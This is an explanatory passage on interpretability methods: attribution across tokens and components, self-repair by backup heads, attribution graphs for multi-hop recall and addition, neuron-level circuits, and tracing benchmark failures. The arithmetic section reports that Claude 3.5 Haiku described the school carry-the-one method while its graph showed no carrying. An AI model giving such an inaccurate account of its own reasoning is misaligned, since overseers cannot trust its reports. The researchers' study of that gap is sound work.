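In a simplified version of a network, token credit and component credit are two ways of adding up the same numbers. Suppose we replace every non-linear step with its slope at the current prompt, which makes the network linear. The edge from $v_j$ to $v_k$ then has the weight $w_{jk} = \partial v_k / \partial v_j$. By the chain rule, the effect of $v_i$ on the output $y$ is a sum over the places it feeds:

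$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial v_i} = \sum_k w_{ik} \frac{\partial y}{\partial v_k}$$

Applying the same rule to each $v_k$, and continuing until every route reaches the output, gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial v_i} = \sum_{p:\, i \to y}\ \prod_{(j,k) \in p} w_{jk}$$

where $p$ runs over all the paths from $v_i$ to $y$. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), who use this formula in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, trace it to work by Bauer in 1974. To get a token's score, we multiply the result by the token's difference from its baseline. (A real embedding has many coordinates, so we also add up the results for all of them.) The token's score is thus the total for all paths that start at that token.

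A component's activation also differs from its baseline because of all the paths that reach it from the tokens. Multiplying that difference by the component's effect on the output gives the total for all paths through the component, whichever token they start from.

In a toy example, the output is the logit of "John", the wrong answer, and the second "John" differs from its baseline by 1. Its path through the copying heads has edge weights 1.5 and 2, which multiply to +3. Its path through the suppressing heads has edge weights 3 and −1, which multiply to −3. The word "store" has no path to this logit.

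| | Copying heads | Suppressing heads | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| "store" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Component score | +3 | −3 | |

Both words score zero, although the network ignores "store" and uses "John" in two ways that cancel out, +3 and −3. A different baseline would not help, because it would multiply both numbers by the same factor. The component scores reveal the two opposing processes, but they can also hide cancellation, since a head that passes on +2 from one name and −2 from another scores zero.

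Du and colleagues point out that any gradient is a sum over paths, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. They propose finding the path with the largest value instead, which takes about as long as computing an ordinary gradient. In the toy example, this would find the +3 path.

### Looking for suppression in the token scores

The cancellation is not exact in GPT-2, so token scores might still contain traces of the suppression. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) looked for these traces with a method that passes the credit for a logit back through the network. At each attention head, the method splits the credit equally among the parts that set the query, the keys and the copied content. A token's score is the total credit that reaches it along all paths.

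The second "John" does not get a negative score for the prediction "John", which would be the obvious sign of suppression, because the model also has a general tendency to repeat names. Chen and colleagues therefore compared 100 sentences that repeat a name with 100 matched sentences that do not, such as one in which Mary and Tom go to the store and John gives the drink. Nothing should suppress "John" in the sentences without repetition. They also measured how much credit "John" gets for predicting "Tom" in these sentences, which indicates how much of its credit comes from its position alone.

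The scores below are percentages of all the positive credit in a sentence. AttnLRP and CP-LRP are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers.

| Credit | Chen and colleagues | AttnLRP | CP-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" for "John", no repeat | 23.9 | 54.5 | 73.9 |
| "John" for "Tom", no repeat | 8.7 | −4.3 | 2.5 |
| First "John" for "John", repeat | 22.2 | 43.7 | 51.9 |
| Second "John" for "John", repeat | 7.3 | 2.1 | 26.2 |
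| Suppression score | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The suppression score is the fall in credit caused by the repetition, divided by the part of the credit that comes from copying. For Chen and colleagues' method this is (23.9 − 7.3) / (23.9 − 8.7), or 1.09. A score of 0 would mean suppression left the copying intact, and a score of 1 would mean it cancelled the copying. All three methods show a large effect. As Chen and colleagues note, nobody knows the true value, so a higher score does not make a method better.

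CP-LRP may show the least suppression because it treats attention weights as fixed. Its scores can reflect the name movers' low attention to "John", but it assigns no negative credit to the signal that directed their attention elsewhere.

Recognising these traces required already knowing about the mechanism. In the scores for the original sentence alone, the second "John" slightly supports the answer "John". It gives less support than the first "John" does, but the two words also differ in position and grammatical role. To interpret the gap as suppression, one has to examine one name's score for a wrong answer and compare it with the score at the same position in a sentence without the repetition. Chen and colleagues had a reason to do this because they knew about the circuit, and they took the three-name sentences from the original study.

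Replacing the second "John" with another name shows, without any knowledge of the heads, that repetition counts against "John". It does not show whether the model directs attention away from "John" or lowers its logit directly. Chen and colleagues could identify the heads only because their method also records the individual paths. When they traced credit back from the name movers' queries, S-inhibition heads appeared in all 300 tests, with a median rank of 1 among the attention heads after the first layer. When they traced it back from the keys, S-inhibition heads appeared in fewer than half of the tests, with a median rank of 10.

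Component scores need a control sentence too. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 are both duplicate token heads, but only the scores for 3.0 look like duplicate detection. When no name occurred twice, the credit 3.0 received for its influence on the S-inhibition heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, while the credit to 0.1, which is in the first layer, rose from 10.8% to 14.7%.

Chen and colleagues also tested five Pythia research models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The second "John" received less credit than the first in all five. Its score was clearly negative in three, where the obvious test would have worked, but slightly positive in the other two.

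### When removing a head changes the others

Component scores can also mislead because other components may compensate when some are removed. Wang and colleagues expected the answer to collapse when they removed all three name movers at once, but the lead fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss. They named the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. Judged by the 5% drop alone, the original name movers would seem hardly to matter, even though they have the largest direct effect on the answer.

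In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured how much this distorts a single head's score. Inserting name mover 9.9's output from a normal run into a run on a three-name sentence raised the right name's lead by 2.575. Replacing its output in the normal run with its output from the three-name sentence lowered the lead by only 0.294, because the rest of the model compensated. The head ranked first of 144 in the first experiment and twelfth in the second.

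The first experiment alone would miss most of the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. These heads have almost no effect when inserted one at a time, because their signals depend on other heads. All nine rank among the top 26 in the second experiment, but only one does in the first.

The negative name movers account for part of the compensation, 39% on this task according to McDougall and colleagues. They suppress whatever name the model is about to copy, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are gone. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments, one negative name mover, head 10.7, lowered the lead by 1.25 when the name movers were present and raised it by 0.27 when they were absent.

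Not every head labeled "backup" contributes more when the name movers are removed. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, the contribution of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and 11.2 went from hurting the answer to helping it, but 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 contributed about the same as before. Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight backup heads by their influence after the removal, using an admittedly arbitrary threshold, so a head could qualify without its influence having grown.

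In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that "backup" heads counteract the name movers all the time, rather than staying idle until something fails, and that ablation only removes what they were counteracting. Instead of removing name movers 9.6 and 9.9, they gradually shifted the heads' outputs towards the values for the opposite answer. A head that switched on only after a failure would show no change at first and then a rise. Of the ten circuit heads in later layers, seven changed roughly in proportion to the shift, in the direction that opposed it. Head 10.7 responded seven times as strongly as any other. The intermediate steps show that the response is gradual, but not that it is exactly linear. Two of the other three heads, including 10.1, did not measurably respond, which fits Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding for 10.1.

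Scores for groups of heads can be just as misleading. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with those from three-name sentences lowered the lead by 3.68, but replacing only the 26 circuit heads lowered it by about 4.8. The remaining heads add 1.44 to the lead when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit heads' outputs are replaced, so no single score describes their effect in both cases.

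Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But McDougall and colleagues found evidence of copy suppression in models trained without it, so dropout is at most part of the explanation.

Compensation also occurs outside this task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one layer of attention heads is ablated, a later layer can take over its function, so a layer's direct contribution to the logits and the damage from removing it are much less closely related than one would expect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models from several families also compensate for the loss of individual heads on ordinary text, though usually incompletely. Ablation therefore measures the damage that remains after other components compensate, which can be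 far less than the ablated component's contribution.

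## Recalling that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas

Unlike the sentence about Mary and John, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" does not contain its answer. A person would normally recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. An input attribution can give credit to "Dallas", "state" and "capital", but it has no score for "Texas", because "Texas" is not one of the inputs.

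A language model might also answer "Austin" without using Texas as an intermediate step. If its training text often mentioned Dallas, capitals and Austin together, it could have memorised a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

### Two mechanisms with the same token scores

Let $D$ be 1 if the prompt contains "Dallas" and 0 if it does not, and let $C$ do the same for "capital". The following two networks produce a score for "Austin", the first from a memorised link and the second by way of an internal unit $T$ that stands for Texas:

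$$\begin{aligned}
\text{memorised:} \quad & y = \text{ReLU}(D + C - 1) \\
\text{two-step:} \quad & T = \text{ReLU}(D), \quad y = \text{ReLU}(T + C - 1)
\end{aligned}$$

Both networks output 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. With a baseline in which neither word is present, the Shapley value and integrated gradients each assign an attribution of one half to each word in both networks. The gradient for each word is 1 in both networks.

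Testing more cities helps only a little. A model that answers correctly for hundreds of small towns has probably not memorised a separate link from each one to its state capital, but it could still use a memorised link for a city as well known as Dallas. A more direct test is to find the unit $T$, which only the two-step network has, and change it. Replacing Texas with California should change the answer to Sacramento, even though the prompt still contains "Dallas".

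### Building an attribution graph

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to look for this step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. The same team explains attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025).

The method starts with a transcoder, a network that learns to imitate an MLP layer. It receives the same input as the layer and predicts the layer's output by way of a large set of sparse features. (A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, does not model what the layer computes.) Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

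$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the prediction of the MLP's output. JumpReLU returns zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Training reduces the prediction error while penalising active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token.

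Substituting these features for the MLP layers produces a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. In a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident. The researchers therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt they study. They add error terms equal to the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs, and they fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their original values. The corrected model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and its only remaining non-linear steps are the features' thresholds.

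The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is its effective weight, the sum over all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and an effective weight of 0.5 on a "Texas" feature. Its edge is then 2. If a "state" feature contributes another 1 and nothing else does, the "Texas" feature receives a total of 3, which it compares with its threshold. Routes that pass through other features appear as separate chains of edges, and adding up the paths gives a node's total effect on the answer.

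Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. It typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour the graph explains by 20%. The edges have no signs at this stage, so two strong paths with opposite effects both count as influential, whereas they would cancel in a token score.

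Finally, researchers read text that activates each remaining feature, check which next tokens it promotes, and group features with similar roles under one label. They can't do this for error terms, which have no readable meaning and no incoming edges, so any part of the computation that passes through one remains unexplained.

The error terms also guarantee that the graph's output matches the model's, so matching outputs aren't evidence that both are computed by the same steps. To compare the steps, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the activations in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over further layers. The researchers treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test them on the original model.

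### The Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for "Dallas", with some contribution from "state", activate a group of features about Texas. Features for "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital", which promotes the names of capital cities. Both groups raise the logit of "Austin", partly through a third group, "say Austin". Besides this two-step path, the graph contains a shortcut, an edge directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

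The labels simplify what the features respond to. For example, one feature in the Texas group responds to the state's law and government, and one "say Austin" feature responds to landmarks in central Texas. Lindsey and colleagues grouped features by the role they seemed to play in this prompt, but they did so before running the interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

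The first interventions suppressed one group at a time by multiplying its activations by −2. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. With the "Dallas" group suppressed, its top answers were other state capitals, Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. With the "say a capital" group suppressed, it produced words that were not capitals.

The second set tested the intermediate step itself. The researchers ran the model on similar prompts about other places, such as "the state containing Oakland", and recorded the features that took the place of Texas. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and inserted the new ones at two or eight times their recorded strength. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

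| City in the other prompt | Features inserted | Strength | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The two-step account predicts all five answers, and a model that had only memorised a link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not produce them. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the last three needed larger insertions because provinces, countries and empires fit less naturally into a circuit that was handling a US state.

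The swaps show that the model can use its internal representation of a state to produce that state's capital, but not how much of the original 98% came by that route. Multiplying the Texas features by −2 removes their support for "Austin" and also pushes against that answer, which could outweigh a substantial shortcut.

The shortcut edge is also hard to interpret. Since a cross-layer feature can write to every later layer, it may combine several of the model's steps into one. Ameisen and colleagues found an example in the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct completion is Denmark. A graph built from single-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path through Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer graph reduced them to features in the first layer. The cross-layer graph also hid how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin"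 could therefore represent either a memorised link or a longer path that the transcoder has compressed.

Other models seem to have both routes too. In a 2025 review, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) describe a similar graph for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The graph has "Texas" features followed by "say Austin" features, and also paths that go straight from Dallas to Austin.

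### Adding 36 and 59

Parallel paths matter even more when the model adds two numbers. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", token scores for the answer 95 could show only that both numbers matter, as they do in any method of addition. The attribution graph contains separate paths for the answer's last digit and its approximate size.

On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. On the least precise of the size paths, a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 promotes sums near 92. Neither path alone determines the sum, but 95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

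Ameisen and colleagues call the features for combinations lookup-table features, and they show why addition needs an intermediate step of this kind. Suppose a feature's input is $g(a) + h(b)$, with one term for each number. A feature for "the sum is 5" must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so both of these inputs must exceed its threshold. But

$$\left[g(1) + h(4)\right] + \left[g(2) + h(3)\right] = \left[g(1) + h(3)\right] + \left[g(2) + h(4)\right]$$

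At least one of the inputs on the right must then exceed the threshold too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds up to 5. Features that each depend on one number therefore cannot produce a general "sum is 5" feature in a single step.

Interventions confirmed that the paths are largely separate. Reversing the sign of the features for the final 6 suppressed the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98 with high confidence. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The 98 might suggest that the model added the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but then reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91.

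When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the 1. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to do it.

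A single graph covers only one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms, since a graph of an addition shows how the model adds two particular numbers, not how it adds any two. For arithmetic, however, Ameisen and colleagues could see exactly which sums each feature responds to by recording its activation on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99.

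The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contains no explicit sum. One example was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal published its first volume in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the correct year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature has the same function in different contexts, which a graph for one sum could not have shown.

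It is less clear whether the model uses lookup tables. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found that language models represent numbers on a helix and appear to add them with trigonometry, much like the Clock algorithm for modular addition. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that transcoders "shatter" such shapes, because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry. A smooth rotation could then appear in the graph as many separate table entries. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts are largely compatible, with the features as coarse and fine versions of the same method. But some of their features, such as one for numbers that begin with 9, do not fit a trigonometric description. As in the dispute over Clock and Pizza, the algorithm researchers find depends partly on the units they use to describe the network.

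### Why many prompts yield little

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The method works poorly on prompts of more than about a hundred tokens, on long chains of internal reasoning, and on obscure names or garbled text, where error terms dominate the graph. Explaining why a model did not do something is also difficult, because the graph leaves out inactive features.

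Another gap comes from fixing the attention weights. The graph shows what information attention heads move, but not why they attend where they do. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, and the model predicts "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it does not show that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, when a multiple-choice question asks for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt without showing how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

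A graph with fixed attention would have the same gap for the sentence about Mary and John. It would connect "Mary" to the answer "Mary" but omit the S-inhibition heads' part in selecting it. Recalling a state capital suits the method better because much of the computation happens in the MLP layers. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues mention one extension of the method that accounts for attention.

### Tracing neurons instead of transcoder features

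A transcoder can introduce steps of its own, so it is useful to know whether the Texas step also appears without one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through the model's original neurons, which leaves no reconstruction error. Measuring the neurons inside each MLP layer, rather than the output of the whole layer, made these circuits about 100 times smaller. Many researchers had assumed they would be too large to be useful. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, about 200 neurons accounted almost completely for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs.

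They then gave the chat version of the model 50 questions about state capitals. For each question, they multiplied every neuron's activation by its gradient, treating the non-linear steps as fixed, and kept the neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the top five answers. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had used, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin".

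This agreement across a different model and different units is less striking than Arora and colleagues find it, because they chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew which groups to look for. The interventions are better evidence. Rescaling the neurons in a group changed the top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

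One neuron from the "say a capital" group had an effect across the whole set of questions. In most cases, scaling its activation to some value between zero and twice its normal level changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Since "Texas" is not in the question, the model must have retrieved it, and it became the answer when the final step failed.

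The follow-up study, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), removed the manual selection. For each neuron, an automatic system calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each possible answer. It then groups neurons with similar profiles, and language models label the groups. The first half of each profile is an ordinary input attribution that treats the neuron's activation as the output to be explained. Token scores can't assign credit to Texas, but they can show which words activated the neurons that represent it, once those neurons have been found.

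The system sorted the neurons from all 50 questions into 64 groups and labelled one of them "Dallas Texas". Setting that group to zero on the Dallas question lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Removing the group is a milder change than the reversal in the Claude experiments, and "Austin" remained the top answer. Its remaining probability could come from a shortcut or from Texas neurons outside the group, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two.

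### Finding the intermediate step automatically

Grouping the features in a graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, which limits how many prompts anyone can study. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model, GPT-5 mini, instead. It describes each feature from five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into labelled groups. The process cost about five cents per graph for the small graphs in this experiment, which had 40 to 80 features each.

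Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions for Gemma-2-2B that require identifying a US state (50 questions) or a country (50 questions) as an intermediate step. The system produced a group for the correct state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature that the system did not group, and in the last, the pruned graph contained no such feature.

GPT-5 mini is given the prompt when it sorts the features, and its training data presumably included where Dallas is, so it might assemble a "Texas" group from loosely related features because the prompt suggests one. Patel and colleagues therefore tested the groups on Gemma itself. Setting a group's activation to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling the activation raised it, including on questions that Gemma had originally answered wrongly. Together, these results make it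 unlikely that the Texas step occurs only on one well-chosen prompt. They do not show how much of each answer depends on the intermediate step and how much on a shortcut.

The automatic labels worked less well for arithmetic because they were too coarse to capture the separate paths. Patel and colleagues also labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had another language model rate how interesting they were, and reviewed the ten most promising themselves, judging two interesting. One was for the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". Many of the active features concerned rivers, although the prompt does not mention water, and Gemma's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River".

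## Finding what a model relied on: a photo tag and benchmark failures

Tracing an answer through a network's internal features can take hours, and someone deciding whether to use the network may not need that detail. Often they only need to know what the model relied on, which input attribution addresses directly. For example, a radiologist may want to know whether an X-ray classifier responds to the bone or to a label in the corner of the film, but not how the network gets from the label to the diagnosis.

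Reliance on an unintended cue is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had learned to respond to subtle expressions on the questioner's face and could not answer without seeing it. Hiding the face exposed the cue by changing the horse's input, without any study of its brain.

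### A photographer's tag on pictures of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) found such a cue in an image classifier. The paper compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics of small image patches and applies a linear rule to them. The two did almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

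The researchers then used layer-wise relevance propagation to make a heatmap for each model. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the other model's highlighted the lower left corner of the photograph, which contained a small tag giving its source. The researchers found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset. The test pictures had them too, so a model could score well by detecting the tag. Apparently nobody had noticed the tags, although PASCAL VOC had been a standard benchmark for years.

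To confirm the finding, Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. The heatmaps suggested what to edit, but the edits are stronger evidence, because relevance propagation can produce convincing maps that reflect little of what a model computes.

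The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them. It predicted "aeroplane" for a shipwreck on dry land, whereas the network still detected evidence of a boat in the wreck's outline.

Inspecting thousands of heatmaps by eye is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work. Their method shrinks all the maps for a class to the same size, links each map to those most similar to it, and divides the linked maps into clusters. This produced four clusters for horses. The maps in one highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The maps in the other two highlighted the tag, with one cluster for portrait pictures and one for landscape pictures.

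Clustering also revealed a cue the neural network was using that the researchers had missed when they looked through its maps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so they had padded the pictures at the edges. The padding in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

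None of these findings required knowing how either model combined its evidence. Input attribution also made it possible to compare a neural network with a model that has no neurons. To prevent the mistake, one could crop the tags from the pictures and retrain the classifier.

### When nobody suspects the cue

The tag was an easy case for a heatmap because it was small, visible and always near the bottom of the picture. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested harder cases with models they had deliberately made flawed. They used sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and in each set they added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background as a cue to the training images of one class.

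To check whether a model had learned the cue, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes. They called a model spurious if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the cue's class, and normal if it assigned fewer than 10% for every cue and class. They then measured how closely each model's heatmaps resembled an ideal map that highlights only the cue. On their similarity measure, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the scores for images with the hospital tag.

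| Images | Gradient, spurious model | Gradient, normal model | Integrated gradients, spurious model | Integrated gradients, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knees | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps usually highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also did so when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the scores were almost the same for both kinds of model, so a highlighted tag was hardly evidence that the model relied on it. None of the methods reliably showed when a model relied on the blurred background. Even a map that highlighted the background could not have shown whether the model used the blur or the objects in the background.

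Someone who doesn't know about a cue may also look only at images that lack it, and a map of an X-ray without a tag cannot highlight the tag. On such images, the maps from spurious and normal models had similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods Adebayo and colleagues tried, so a person with both models might notice a difference. But practitioners rarely have a normal version of their model to compare against, and they could not tell from the difference what caused it.

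Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants who saw only a spurious model's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave it a median of 3, whether or not they had been told about possible cues, so the maps raised some doubt but didn't lead people to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, knew about the possible cues and saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class responds to a concept that the user defines in advance.

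Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can confirm a model's reliance on a visible cue that someone already suspects, provided the heatmap is for an image containing the cue and for the class associated with it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes their wider conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective even for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a measure for comparing how well different types of method detect them.

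Heatmaps can reveal an unsuspected cue if the inspected images contain it and a person can recognise it. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not suspect the tag in the horse pictures until they saw it highlighted. They had two advantages over many practitioners. A fifth of the horse pictures contained the tag, so it was likely to turn up in any sample, and they had a second classifier whose map looked different. Clustering a whole dataset makes it easier to find images that contain the cue, but it doesn't help a person recognise a cue such as blur. In both studies, the decisive evidence that a model relied on the cue came from adding or removing it.

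### Failures of language models on benchmarks

In a language model, the inputs that might be to blame for a wrong answer are words in the prompt. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often token scores explain a wrong answer, and how often an attribution graph helps when they don't. They collected failures of small models from the open Qwen3 series on four benchmarks.

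| Benchmark | Task | Model size (parameters) | Failures | Usable for analysis | Average input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.6 billion | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step tasks with software tools | 4 billion | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 0.6 billion | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 0.6 billion | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

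A wrong answer may be hundreds of tokens long, so Tan and colleagues first reduced each failure to a choice between two tokens. They used four other language models to find candidates for the first token at which the answer went wrong, and people checked the candidates. The researchers then looked for a contrast token, a replacement for the wrong token that would turn the response back toward a correct answer. The quantity to explain was the wrong token's logit minus the contrast token's, the same kind of difference as the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John".

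Tan and colleagues divided this difference among the prompt's tokens with AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation. A positive score means that a prompt token favoured the wrong output token, and a negative score that it favoured the contrast token. They kept only cases where the difference was greater than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely as the contrast token.

Most failures were excluded because no single replacement token would have corrected the answer, including about two thirds of all failures on IFEval and GAIA2. The results therefore apply to mistakes that happen at one identifiable point, not to those that build up over many steps.

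When the token scores did not explain a failure, the researchers built an attribution graph. It is coarser than the graphs for the Dallas question, because each node is the whole internal state at one token position and layer instead of a readable feature. Each usable failure had one of three outcomes: the token scores revealed the problem, only the graph did, or neither did.

Token scores were enough to explain most failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but many MATH failures remained unexplained even with a graph. Of 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH counted in an appendix, token scores explained 34 (60%) and gave no clue to the other 23 (40%). The appendix says these are all the usable failures from the three benchmarks, but the percentages in the table imply about 145.

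In a first round, two annotators labelled samples independently. Their counts imply that either the token scores or the graph explained 18 of 21 failures on IFEval and 12 of 19 on EvalPlus, but only 5 of 16 on MATH. These figures are approximate because the annotators had not yet agreed on how to apply the categories.

The most common problem was that a relevant word received too little credit. The task in one IFEval prompt was to write a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against that comma, but it received a negative score in the 4-billion-parameter model and not in the smallest one.

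In other cases the model gave too much weight to an irrelevant token. One EvalPlus problem was to find the even digits between two numbers, a and b, which could come in either order. The code should have counted up from the smaller number, but the model started from a. Attribution traced much of this error to the "a" in the function's first line, which the model seems to have copied.

### Copying "First" instead of giving the answer

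In one IFEval failure, the prompt asked for two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets, and told the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. The model repeated the request correctly. It should then have begun its answer with a double angle bracket, but it wrote "First", the next word in the prompt. The logit for "First" was 5.25 higher than the logit for the bracket, or odds of about 190 to 1.

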